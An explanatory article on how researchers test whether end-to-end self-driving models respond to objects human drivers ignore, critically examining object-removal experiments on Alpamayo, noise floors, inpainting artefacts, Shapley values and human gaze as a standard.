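# Why end-to-end driving models may respond to objects that human drivers ignore, and what that implies for trusting learned planners

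## What is an end-to-end driving model, and when does it respond to an object?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as one system to turn sensor data, usually camera images, into a planned path or driving commands. The planned path, or planned trajectory, is a short list of positions for the car to occupy over the next few seconds. Older self-driving systems use separate programs to detect objects, predict where they will move, and plan around them. End-to-end models have been displacing that design for several years, but it is harder to find out why they plan a particular path.

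Researchers can test whether a model responds to an object by erasing that object from the image and running the model again. Sometimes the plan changes even though a human driver would ignore the object. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which a ball-shaped roadside fixture ranked as more influential on the plan than a person crossing the road, though the rankings changed considerably from one run to the next. Whether the plan changes is a separate question from whether the change is a mistake.

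### One camera frame, two designs

For example, a single frame from the front camera of a car driving at about 30 km/h in a city might show a cyclist ahead, a parked van, a pedestrian who has just reached the far pavement, and a bollard by the kerb.

In a modular system, a detector turns the frame into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 18 metres ahead and slightly to the right, or a stationary van. A prediction module forecasts how each object will move. A planner, often hand-written, searches for a path that follows the route and stays clear of the forecasts, and a controller converts the path into steering and pedal commands. A person can read what passes between the modules. If the car swerves for a bollard, an engineer can check the list and may find that the detector labelled it a pedestrian. If the planner's rules contain nothing about bollards beyond the kerb, a correctly labelled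 bollard there cannot change the path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this ability to inspect the system as the attraction of the design. It also describes two drawbacks. Engineers tune each module to its own score, which may have little to do with good planning, and each hand-over loses information that was in the image.

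In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small single-camera model that is a clear example of the other design. An image network cuts the frame into patches and turns each patch into a vector of numbers. Another vector, the query, encodes the car's recent motion and its route instruction (left, right or straight on). Four transformer blocks then add information from the patch vectors to the query, giving some patches more weight than others. The model uses the result to compute a set of candidate trajectories, scores each one, and outputs the one with the best score. No step produces a list of objects that would include the cyclist. The bollard's pixels enter the same mixture as the cyclist's, and the weight each gets depends on what the network learned in training.

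Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, write that end-to-end designs remove the interfaces that once allowed module-level testing. This is true of the single-camera model above but only partly true of UniAD, a much-studied research model from 2023, which has recognisable parts for tracking, mapping, forecasting and predicting occupied space, all organised around the final plan. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, froze those parts and replaced only the learned planner with hand-written ones. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 simulated runs. In 31 of them, the best replacement completed the route with the same perception, so the fault in those runs lay in UniAD's planner. Module-level testing is therefore still possible to some extent when a model has readable intermediate outputs. But UniAD's planner also uses internal features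 that a person can't read, so a correct object list would not prove that the bollard had no influence.

Vision-language-action models are a newer family built on a language model. They take in images, can write text about them, and output a trajectory. Alpamayo, the NVIDIA model that Panda and colleagues examined, is one of them.

### Who drives with these models

Wayve, a London company, began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in rides it calls supervised and autonomous (Wayve, 2026). Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires a human on board because the cars run under private-hire licences, and that Britain's permit route for driverless services is unused. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reports that Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road for paying customers in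 Austin, Texas, the same day, at a launch closed to the press and the public. Both companies use end-to-end models, but Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Wayve designs its system for a range of sensors.

Waymo, which sells rides in about a dozen cities, runs end-to-end AI alongside hand-coded rules and maps. It told Reuters that "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", as Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports. In the same article, the technology chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, complains that it is hard to look into the system and see how it makes decisions. NVIDIA also keeps a classical stack in its design for production cars. That stack and an Alpamayo-type stack each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks between them in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026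 イベントリポート* (2026), an account of a Japanese industry conference. The main disagreement is therefore about what else to put in the car with end-to-end learning, more than about whether to use it.

The published removal experiments use research models such as Alpamayo, and their results may not apply to the software in Wayve's or Tesla's cars.

### Learning from recordings

Most of these models learn by imitation. The training program gives the network a recorded moment, compares the trajectory it outputs with what an expert driver did next, and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap. The expert may be a person or, in simulation, a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the scene. Imitation scales well because recordings are plentiful, but errors can compound, a weakness that Guan and colleagues trace through a decade of work. Once the model strays a little from the expert's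 path, it ends up in situations that are rare in the recordings, makes more errors, and strays further. For responses to irrelevant objects, it matters more that the recordings contain the expert's path but not the reasons for it. If the expert slowed down near a cyclist and a bollard, the network can't tell from the target trajectory which one was the cause.

Besides images, most models receive the ego status, which consists of the car's speed, acceleration, recent motion and route command. A planner needs this because the car's path over the next three seconds depends heavily on its current speed. But a model can rely on ego status so much that it makes little use of the cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on ego status alone. Its plans were on average 0.35 m from the human path, compared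 with 0.37 m for VAD, a full end-to-end model with cameras. When they fed VAD blank images, its perception collapsed but its plans got only slightly worse. Setting its speed input to 100 m/s, however, made the plans absurd. Part of the explanation is that 73.9% of the test data is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right.

If blanking the whole camera image barely changes a model's plan, a small change after erasing one bollard is weak evidence of how the model treats bollards. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports each model's response to an object's removal relative to its response to blanked cameras.

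### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the model's planned trajectory with a recording, without the model driving. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what its cameras pick up next, so its errors can build up and it has to recover from them.

Three test beds come up repeatedly. nuScenes is a collection of city drives recorded in Boston and Singapore and cut into scenes of about 20 seconds. Researchers mostly use it open-loop. CARLA is a simulator, built on a game engine, in which a model drives whole routes in closed loop. NAVSIM falls between open and closed loop. The model produces a four-second plan from one recorded moment of real driving, and a simulator then carries out that plan while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, scores the outcome for safety, progress and comfort instead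 of closeness to the human path.

The choice of test changes which planner looks best. Among the hand-written planners tested in Look, the one closest to the human path on nuScenes had an error of 0.735 m and scored 34.9 out of 100 in a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. Another planner had a larger error, 0.871 m, but scored 41.8 in the simulator. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's camera input with information stored from earlier drives past the same spot. The model could not see the traffic around it, yet it scored 91.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with working cameras. The same substitution lowered performance far more on a CARLA-based benchmark. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to the right objects, or to any objects at all.

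### What counts as a response

Here a model "responds" to an object if its plan with the object differs from its plan without it, everything else being equal. This is the object removal test. The size of the difference, the object influence, is usually an average distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - q_t\rVert$$

where $p_t$ is the planned position at step $t$ with the object present, $q_t$ the position at the same step after removal, and $T$ the number of steps. Panda and colleagues use this formula after averaging several sampled trajectories for each picture, because Alpamayo picks its trajectories partly at random.

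In an invented example, a car travels at 8 m/s and its model outputs six positions half a second apart, as UniAD does. Each position gives the distance forward and then the distance to the left, in metres. Somebody erases a bollard on the right-hand kerb.

| Time ahead | Plan with bollard | Plan without bollard | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.00, 0.00 | 4.00, 0.00 | 0.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 7.94, 0.08 | 8.00, 0.00 | 0.1 m |
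| 1.5 s | 11.88, 0.16 | 12.00, 0.00 | 0.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 15.76, 0.32 | 16.00, 0.00 | 0.4 m |
| 2.5 s | 19.58, 0.56 | 20.00, 0.00 | 0.7 m |
| 3.0 s | 23.40, 0.80 | 24.00, 0.00 | 1.0 m |

The distances add up to 2.4 m, so the average displacement is 0.4 m. With the bollard in view, the car would move slightly left and slow down a little.

Whether a 0.4 m change is meaningful depends on the noise floor, which is how far the plan moves between runs when nothing relevant has changed. If the researcher reruns the model a hundred times on the unedited picture and the plans differ by less than 0.25 m in 99 of those runs, 0.4 m stands out. If the reruns often differ by 0.6 m, the bollard may have had no effect. Even a strict threshold lets through some false alarms. Erasing 3,000 objects and counting every change above the 99th percentile of the noise as a response should produce about 30 of them.

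Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, set such a floor for PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that takes a list of objects instead of images. Deleting an object's entry from the list removes it exactly. But reordering the list also shifted the plan, so they measured those shifts and set the floor at the 99th percentile, which was 2.0 m/s for planned speed and 1.5 m for the planned path. An object counts as relevant if removing it shifts the plan by more than either value. The bollard's 0.4 m would fall well short, but the floor is specific to this model and measure, so it should not be applied to UniAD. Testing an end-to-end model adds another source of noise, because the researcher has to repaint the image where the object was, and the repainting can itself change the plan.

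An object may still influence the model even if the result falls below the floor. For example, if a red light and a stopped car are each enough to keep the vehicle from moving, erasing only one of them may change nothing.

### Why a response may not show

A passenger in the example above would probably feel nothing. The two plans agree for the first half-second and differ by 10 cm after one second, and a car that replans several times a second will have replaced either plan by then. The controller also may not use the part of the plan that changed. PlanT 2.0 outputs eight timed positions, but only the third and fourth set the speed, so a shift in the last four doesn't affect braking. A separate set of path points controls the steering.

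A model can respond to an object by not doing something it would otherwise do. A car following a lorry at a steady 50 km/h is not braking, but the model might plan to speed up sharply if the lorry were not there. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez give the example of a slow vehicle on a multi-lane road, which can lead the planner to change lanes while barely changing speed. Conversely, if a car brakes next to a bollard, the bollard did not necessarily cause the braking.

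### What it means for a driver to ignore something

The claim that a model responds to things that drivers ignore needs a definition of "ignore," which has at least four senses.

A driver may ignore an object by never looking at it, or by looking and doing nothing, as with a glance at a pedestrian who has reached the far pavement. Eye movements can show that a driver didn't look, but the object may still have guided the driver, since people keep clear of a kerb without staring at it. Some earlier research, which Lusvarghi and Gozalvez review, relies on the driver's actions and defines risk objects as those that make a human driver stop or change lane.

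A driver might also call the object unimportant when asked. Other studies ask people to label the objects that matter for a safe decision, but these labels may not match how people drive. For example, most people would mark a child standing at the kerb as important, including drivers who pass without changing speed.

Finally, the driver might have driven the same way if the object had not been there. Only this sense matches the object removal test, and it is the hardest to establish for a human, because outside a simulator nobody can drive the same street at the same moment with one bollard missing. Human drivers also have a noise floor, since no one takes exactly the same line twice. A driver who repeated the stretch in the example might well take a line 40 cm away from the first, even with the bollard in place both times.

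## What happens to the planned path when one object is erased from the picture?

Panda and colleagues ran the object removal test about three thousand times on Alpamayo 1. Their results include the roadside fixture that ranked above a person crossing the road. They also traced the effects of the erasures through the model's layers, but the claim about irrelevant objects is based on the model's behaviour.

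### From street scenes to pairs of pictures

The pictures come from nuScenes. For each scene, the researchers counted objects in the front-camera frames with YOLOv8, an object detector, and kept the frame with the most. They used only frames preceded by at least 1.6 seconds of recorded motion, because Alpamayo takes that much motion history as input. From these they sampled 210 frames with 6 to 32 objects each, so the sample leans towards crowded streets.

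A segmentation network, SAM2, then turned each detector box into a mask, the set of pixels belonging to the object. Google's Gemini image-editing tool repainted those pixels with a plausible background, a technique called inpainting. A frame with 15 objects yields 15 edited pictures, each missing one object. The researchers produced 3,062 edited pictures, about 14.6 per frame, and paired each with its original.

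They ran Alpamayo on the whole set three times, each time with a different random seed. A seed sets the random numbers the model uses to draw its trajectories, so changing it helps show how much of a result is due to chance.

For each picture the model draws $K$ trajectories of $T$ positions each, and the researchers average them into a mean trajectory:

$$\bar p_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}$$

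The average deviation, AD, is the object influence $D$ defined earlier, measured between the mean trajectory for the edited picture and the one for the original. The final deviation, FD, is the gap at the last planned position alone:

$$FD = \lVert \bar p_T^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar p_T^{\,\text{original}}\rVert$$

Averaging the samples keeps one strange trajectory from determining the result, but it can yield a plan that the model never produced. This happens, for example, when half the sampled plans pass a parked van on the left and half wait behind it. Neither number compares the plan with what a human did.

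### Which objects moved the plan

| Erased object | Cases | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of cases, AD (m) | Mean FD (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 |
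| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 |
| Everything else | 66 | 0.403 | 0.130–0.580 | 1.154 |

The shifts vary widely around their means. Erasing a car shifted the plan by less than 40 cm in three quarters of cases, but the largest shift was 7.8 m, and a few cases like that raise the average. The differences between classes are small by comparison. Panda and colleagues point out that erasing traffic lights shifts the plan more on average than erasing people, but the difference is 2.4 cm.

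In every row, FD is between 2.6 and 2.9 times AD. A gap that grows steadily with time would give a ratio of 2, and one that grows with the square of time, as when two cars differ by a constant acceleration, would give 3. The typical erasure therefore acts roughly like a small, steady change in acceleration, forwards or sideways. When a person is erased, the mean final gap is 1.3 m, which over Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan corresponds to a difference in acceleration of about 0.06 m/s². Gentle braking for a red light is about 1 or 2 m/s², so erasing a pedestrian changes the plan, on average, by far less than a decision to stop or go would.

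Erasing a red light moved the plan by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one, among the 119 of 531 traffic lights whose colour the researchers could read from the pixels. A difference in this direction is desirable, since a missing red light removes a reason to wait, while a missing green light usually changes nothing. But cars also tend to be stationary or slowing at red lights and moving at green ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the light's colour from that of the car's own speed.

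Larger objects also tended to affect the planned path more. The most influential object in a frame covered 38,706 pixels on average, the next one 13,932, and objects below fifth place under 5,000. But across all objects the correlation between size and AD was only 0.25, so size accounts for about 6% of the variation. The study can't distinguish between several possible explanations for the link. Large objects are often closer, and so more relevant. They also hide more of the street, so the editing tool has to fill in more. And repainting a larger area changes more of the picture.

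Counting how often each type of object ranks first in its frame gives a similar result. If every object had the same chance, about 6.8% would rank first. Buses ranked first 19.1% of the time and trucks 16.4%. People (7.9%) and traffic lights (7.7%) were close to chance, and cars (5.0%) were below it. Fire hydrants have the second-highest mean in the table, but none ranked first. With only 17 cases, a few large values are enough to produce that mean.

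### The tennis racket and other odd cases

In one frame the most influential object was a "tennis racket". In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed influenced the plan more than one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light facing away from the camera more than the car directly ahead. The ball-shaped fixture is another example. Panda and colleagues write that such cases "seem to be the rule, not the exception".

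The object labeled a tennis racket is probably something else. The standard version of YOLOv8 has 80 everyday labels, including tennis rackets, suitcases and potted plants but not bollards or traffic cones. It either gives unfamiliar street furniture the nearest label or fails to detect it, and undetected objects are never tested. As a result, the test includes very few objects that drivers ignore. Hydrants, umbrellas and the "everything else" row make up 103 of the 3,062 erasures, about 3%, and that last row also includes motorcycles and stop signs, which drivers don't ignore.

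Alpamayo's response to the pedestrian who had already crossed has another possible explanation. The model received a single still picture, which often doesn't show whether someone standing near the far kerb has just arrived or is about to set off. It may therefore be reasonable for the model to allow for both.

### How much of the ranking is signal?

An object's rank changed a good deal from one seed to the next. The gap between its best and worst rank over the three runs averaged 4.7 places by AD and 4.6 by FD. For comparison, suppose that each run put the $n$ objects in a frame in random order. The expected gap would then be

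$$\frac{n^2-1}{2n}$$

which is about 7.3 for 14.6 objects. (Crowded frames contribute more objects to the average, so the true random figure is a little higher.) The rankings are therefore better than random, and the model does respond to something about these objects or their places in the picture. But an object that typically wanders over a third of the list is hard to rank at all, and a claim that one particular fixture outranked one particular pedestrian needs more support than three runs can give.

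The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often its most influential objects stay in the top three across runs. According to the text, 14.6% do. In the table, 14.6% keep their exact rank and 39.7% stay in the top three. The table is more likely to be right. The text has other signs of haste, such as the placeholder "X, Y" where the figure for buses should be. Either figure is above chance, since random ordering would keep about 4% of these objects in the top three through both other runs.

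Panda and colleagues found that the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the frame's mean in 70.5% of frames, and 2.43 above it on average. They take this to mean that some object or region in a typical frame has a disproportionate influence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the largest of 15 random draws from an exponential distribution, a standard example of a skewed distribution, is also about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on average. Any frame with many small shifts and a few larger ones would have a "dominant" object by this measure, even if a different object ranked first each time.

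Erasing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's path in 1,468 of 2,975 cases (49.3%). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model takes in the whole scene and doesn't simply track the most safety-critical road user. But the difference from 50% is well within chance, and about 50% is what we would expect if most erasures only reshuffled the model's random draws. We would also expect about 50% if the model used every object in some subtle way that helped as often as it hurt, so the result isn't evidence for either explanation.

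### The missing comparisons

The most important missing measurement is the noise floor, which for this test would have to cover both the random sampling and the effect of repainting, measured for example on patches of empty road. The table is a partial substitute, because it shows that a quarter of car erasures moved the plan by less than 5.4 cm. Random sampling and repainting together can't have added much in those cases, but there is no such limit for the rest.

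Erasing clutter (an umbrella, a hydrant or something from the "everything else" row) moved Alpamayo 1's planned path by 0.28 to 0.54 m on average, while erasing a car moved it by 0.35 m. The model may really respond to benches about as much as to cars, many of which are parked or far away, and that would be an important discovery. Or a good part of every figure in the table may be an artefact that has nothing to do with the erased object. Without a noise floor, we can't tell which explanation is right.

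The study also has no human baseline. Nobody asked drivers which objects in the 210 frames they would have driven past, so the researchers themselves judged that a human would ignore the fixture.

The model was also working with unusual inputs. Alpamayo normally takes the four latest frames from each of four cameras, sixteen images in all, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). Panda and colleagues gave it a single still from the front camera and blanked the others. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the edit, since otherwise they would have had to erase the object consistently from every view, but it means they tested the model without most of the input it had learned to use.

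Two other experiments suggest that the format of the camera input matters. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and cars into the vehicle's path instead of erasing them. Showing a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead to Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, raised its share of safe plans by 35.7 percentage points on recordings of the kind it was trained on. The gain was 17.6 points on NAVSIM recordings, which had three cameras and more widely spaced frames. The scenes also differed, so the inputs may not explain the whole gap. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a different driving model, VaVAM. When the model received one repeated frame instead of a video clip, its plans became too short to reach the obstacle ahead.

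### What inpainting does to the picture

The simplest way to remove an object is to cover it with a black or grey shape. But the model's training data probably included no streets with such shapes in them, so the plan may change because of the shape rather than the object's absence. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, notes that covering an object exactly along its outline leaves a silhouette, from which a model can often still recognise the object. A full rectangle hides the silhouette but also covers parts of neighbouring objects.

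Goldshmidt's compromise was to cover the rectangle and then uncover any neighbouring objects inside it. In a test with GPT-4o answering questions about photographs, this method ranked the right object first 60.6% of the time, against 57.6% for tight masks and 53.2% for plain rectangles. So the choice of mask alone can change which object appears to matter most.

Inpainting avoids the black shape by making the edited picture look ordinary, but it can leave traces of the object, such as a car's shadow, its reflection or the red glow of its tail lights on a wet road. Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate frames edited with three removal tools out of five. ObjectClear, which is designed to remove such traces, scored 4.67 for removing them, while the other two tools scored 3.21 and 3.44. The researchers used ObjectClear to erase each object from every camera and frame in which it appeared,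 and discarded cases where visible traces remained.

An edited picture can also contain things that were never there. Nobody knows what was behind the bus, so the tool may paint an empty lane there, and the plan may then speed up because of that lane. The increase in speed is a real effect of removing the bus, but it depends on what the tool painted.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Beyond the Leaderboard*, 2026) ran the checks that the Alpamayo 1 study lacks. They erased pedestrians from real frames and tested six planners, including Alpamayo 1.5. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original picture but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. Pasting repainted patches onto empty road changed the plans only 5–17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did. Nobody has tested whether Gemini's repainting has a similarly small effect. If it does, artefacts would account for a modest part of the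 deviations in the table, and random sampling would be the larger concern.

Yang and colleagues also darkened and tinted the pictures to imitate night, leaving every object in place, and the results were less reassuring. Erasing the pedestrian moved Alpamayo 1.5's plan only a quarter as far as the night edit did, and less than half as far for all six planners. The night edit is much more drastic than a slight colour shift from an editing tool, but the result shows that these planners can react strongly to changes unrelated to any object. Anyone running a removal test therefore needs to show that the rest of the picture stayed the same.

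### Two red lights and a pedestrian

Redundant cues, such as the red light and the stopped car mentioned earlier, would remain a problem even with a perfect eraser and a deterministic model. Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing with two red lights and a pedestrian in front of it, and a ball-shaped fixture on the pavement. Either light or the pedestrian alone is enough to make the model plan to stay put, while the fixture has no effect. If both lights and the pedestrian were missing, the model would plan to drive off, and the average deviation would be 6 m.

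| Object | Deviation when it alone is erased | Deviation when it alone is added to an empty scene | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left red light | 0 m | 6 m | 2 m |
| Right red light | 0 m | 6 m | 2 m |
| Pedestrian | 0 m | 6 m | 2 m |
| Fixture | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

Erasing one object at a time leaves the planned path unchanged each time, as if the car were waiting for no reason. If a little noise from sampling and repainting then makes the four measured changes 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 m, the fixture ranks first, above a pedestrian on the crossing, even though the model ignores the fixture completely. The Alpamayo 1 study found this kind of oddity. Panda and colleagues recognise the problem and use almost the same example, a person on a crosswalk and two red signals. They probably made the problem more common by choosing the most crowded frame of each scene.

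Erasing one object at a time can miss a relevant object when another has the same effect on the path. One remedy is to start from an empty scene and add objects one at a time. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) argues for this using the example of a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the other still blocks the turn. Adding either to an empty junction makes the waiting car stop, so both count as relevant. The paper tests the idea on Autoware, a modular driving system whose planner accepts a list of objects, so an empty scene is easy to create. With camera images, every object would first have to be erased, and the editing tool would have to make up most of the resulting scene.

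Adding objects one at a time to an empty scene can miss effects that depend on a combination of objects. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb and a zebra crossing may each matter little alone but together be a reason to slow down. Each would score zero when added alone, but erasing either from the full scene would reveal the effect.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with both situations. Imagine the objects entering an empty scene one by one in random order, with each one credited for whatever change it causes on arrival. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

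$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all objects, $S$ is a group that has already entered, and $v(S)$ is the effect with only that group present. In the example, whichever of the two lights and the pedestrian enters first is credited with the full 6 m, and the other two get nothing. Each enters first in a third of the orderings, so each averages 2 m.

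Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation, because 15 objects can be present or absent in 32,768 combinations. Goldshmidt's method, PixelSHAP, estimates them from a sample of these combinations. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), which applies PixelSHAP to street scenes, reports that it usually takes 100 to 300 model runs for 10 to 15 objects. The method can't settle the dispute about Alpamayo because it scores changes in a model's written answers, not in a trajectory. Its traffic test checks whether it finds the object that people had chosen as the subject of a question, so a model might pass and still steer around hydrants.

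Removing a whole type of input can mislead researchers in the same way. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) set one input at a time to zero in a model that drove in the CARLA simulator. Removing the list of obstacles hardly changed the model's performance, and they concluded that the list was insignificant for planning. But the model also had camera and lidar features that covered the same obstacles, and removing those made its performance much worse. The model may therefore have used the list even though it duplicated information from other inputs.

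### Do other experiments agree?

The studies found that a single object usually has little influence on the plan, even when it should have a lot. Yang and colleagues looked for cases where a planner that couldn't see the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person's recorded path. They found 787, including some where they fed the planners a higher speed than the real one. Restoring the pedestrian both moved the plan by half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). When plans did shift noticeably at the recorded speed, the direction was close to random, with the car ending up substantially further from the pedestrian in 43 cases and substantially closer in 42. The accuracy figures for Alpamayo 1 were similarly close to chance.

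Inserting an object gives the same result with cleaner images. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered each pedestrian or car into every relevant camera view and frame, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They placed it where the self-driving car would hit it within two seconds. In the best result from any of the six models, 62% of plans were still unsafe. AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model, moved its plan by less than 5 cm in 34.9% of the cases with a crossing pedestrian. A large shift can also be unsafe. In *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark of hazards edited into street scenes, some planners swerved a long way in the wrong direction.

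Cercola and colleagues built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane, so they didn't have to repaint any images. In the scenes with the obstacle, 58.1% of the trajectories sampled from Alpamayo 1.5 ran into it. In a separate test on real recordings, removing the car's motion history changed the planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. If the plan depends that heavily on the car's own motion, most single objects will have only a small effect on it, and the ranking of objects by effect will be easy to disturb.

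Manalu and colleagues instead erased whatever the model's output gave as the reason for its action. Even then, the trajectory sometimes stayed about the same. In their tests, blanking all the cameras moved the trajectory planned by Alpamayo-R1 (the name under which NVIDIA first published Alpamayo 1) by 3.24 m on average. The 0.458 m shift from erasing a person is about a seventh of that, though the two figures come from different recordings and camera set-ups.

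None of these experiments erased hydrants, bollards or other street furniture, so the only evidence for those objects is still the handful of cases in the Alpamayo 1 study. The closest other test is a score Yang and colleagues calculated for pedestrians who required no reaction, where erasing the person should not change the plan. Of the six planners, Alpamayo 1.5 did best, with a score corresponding to a shift of about 9 cm, and SimLingo, which was trained in simulation, did worst, at about 41 cm.

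The 9 cm gap is an average over 2.5 seconds, while the 0.458 m that Panda and colleagues report for people is an average over 6.4 seconds. If the gap grows with the square of time, 9 cm over the shorter period becomes a little under 60 cm over the longer one. The two studies may therefore have measured responses of about the same size, and much of the apparent difference may come from the different time spans.

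## How can a mistaken response be told from a sensible one?

A removal test can show that a model responded to an object, but deciding whether the response was a mistake requires a standard for what a plan should consider. Researchers have used three: where human drivers look, which objects people consider important or have stopped for, and whether an object could physically affect the car. These standards often give different results for the same object.

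### Where drivers look

Eye-tracking data are plentiful. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024) counts over forty public datasets on drivers' attention. Xia, Zhang and colleagues introduced one of them, the Berkeley DeepDrive Attention dataset (BDD-A), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2018). They selected 1,232 dashcam clips from busy areas, each running from 6.5 seconds before a braking event to 3.5 seconds after it.

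The gaze data in BDD-A came from 45 people with at least a year's driving experience who watched the clips in a laboratory, not from the people who drove the cars. They imagined they were driving instructors in the passenger seat and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. At least four people watched each clip, and the researchers merged their gaze into one heat map per frame.

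An object detector then found the pedestrians in the frames. Xia and colleagues call the 33% that the viewers had attended to "important" pedestrians. This only means that enough gaze fell on them, and a viewer may have looked at someone because of a bright coat. The label is therefore an uncertain basis for a removal test in which erasing one of the other 67% should leave the plan unchanged.

Xia and colleagues recorded gaze in a laboratory because an eye tracker in a car records only one point at a time, and drivers spend some of that time looking at trees and buildings. On 200 clips from DR(eye)VE, a dataset recorded in moving cars, the real drivers' heat maps covered significantly fewer cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the laboratory viewers' maps did. When 32 people online were asked which map was closer to where a good driver would look, they chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736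 trials. BDD-A is therefore closer to an opinion about good driving than to a record of what drivers do. Every BDD-A clip contains braking, so the dataset also provides little evidence about uneventful streets, where a driver would ignore most things.

Drivers can also use objects they never look at directly, because peripheral vision picks up motion outside the narrow central region of sharp sight, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains. Drivers sometimes look straight at something without taking it in, which road-safety researchers call "looked but failed to see".

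*Looking at the right stuff* (2019) adds that billboards and brightly coloured buildings attract drivers' eyes, and that drivers look at the road ahead for most of a drive. In one of its examples, models trained only on gaze picked out the car in front but missed a jaywalking pedestrian. A planner judged by where drivers look could therefore pass for responding to a billboard and fail for responding to the pedestrian.

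It also matters whose gaze it is. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* found that people who searched street scenes in a focused way performed better than those who explored them more widely.

### Do models that look elsewhere do worse?

If gaze were a good standard, models that attend to the same things as people should make better judgements. Ryu and Wallraven (2026) tested this in *Mind the Gap* with 100 clips, half of which ended in a crash. They cut each clip into five overlapping two-second segments, the last ending half a second before the crash or, in the safe clips, half a second before the end. Thirty licensed drivers watched the segments in random order and predicted whether an accident was about to happen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Five general-purpose vision-language models did the same task.

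The drivers' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed accidents against false alarms, rose from 0.46 on the earliest segments to 0.88 on the last. The scores of the best two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-o4-mini, rose only from about 0.55 to 0.62. These are small or older models by late 2026, so the gap may be different for newer ones.

Ryu and Wallraven also estimated how much each pixel contributed to the answers of the models with open weights. They ranked seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people, road surface and sky, by how much attention each received, and compared each model's ranking with the drivers'. The best of these models was InternVL-3, but at every stage before the crash its ranking matched the drivers' rankings less closely than those rankings matched one another.

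But agreement with human attention had little to do with accuracy. Agreement differed significantly between clips that models judged well and clips that they judged badly in only one of six comparisons. That comparison covered ordinary driving with a prompt telling the model what to watch, and the rank correlation was 0.48 for the well-judged clips and 0.36 for the others. Six tests at the 1% level have about a 6% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Brightening the parts of the picture where people had looked improved the open models by about 4% and the commercial ones by less than 1%.

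*Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, supports the same conclusion. In it, 71 people drove towards a fork in virtual reality, knowing that one branch led off a cliff. At the last moment, trees blocked the other branch. Thirty observers and several AI models then watched clips and predicted which way each driver would go. As the fork approached, the models' predictions improved while their agreement with human attention fell to little or none. Just before the event, the models predicted better than the observers. A model can evidently be right while using different parts of the picture from those people attend to, so a difference in attention isn't a mistake in itself.

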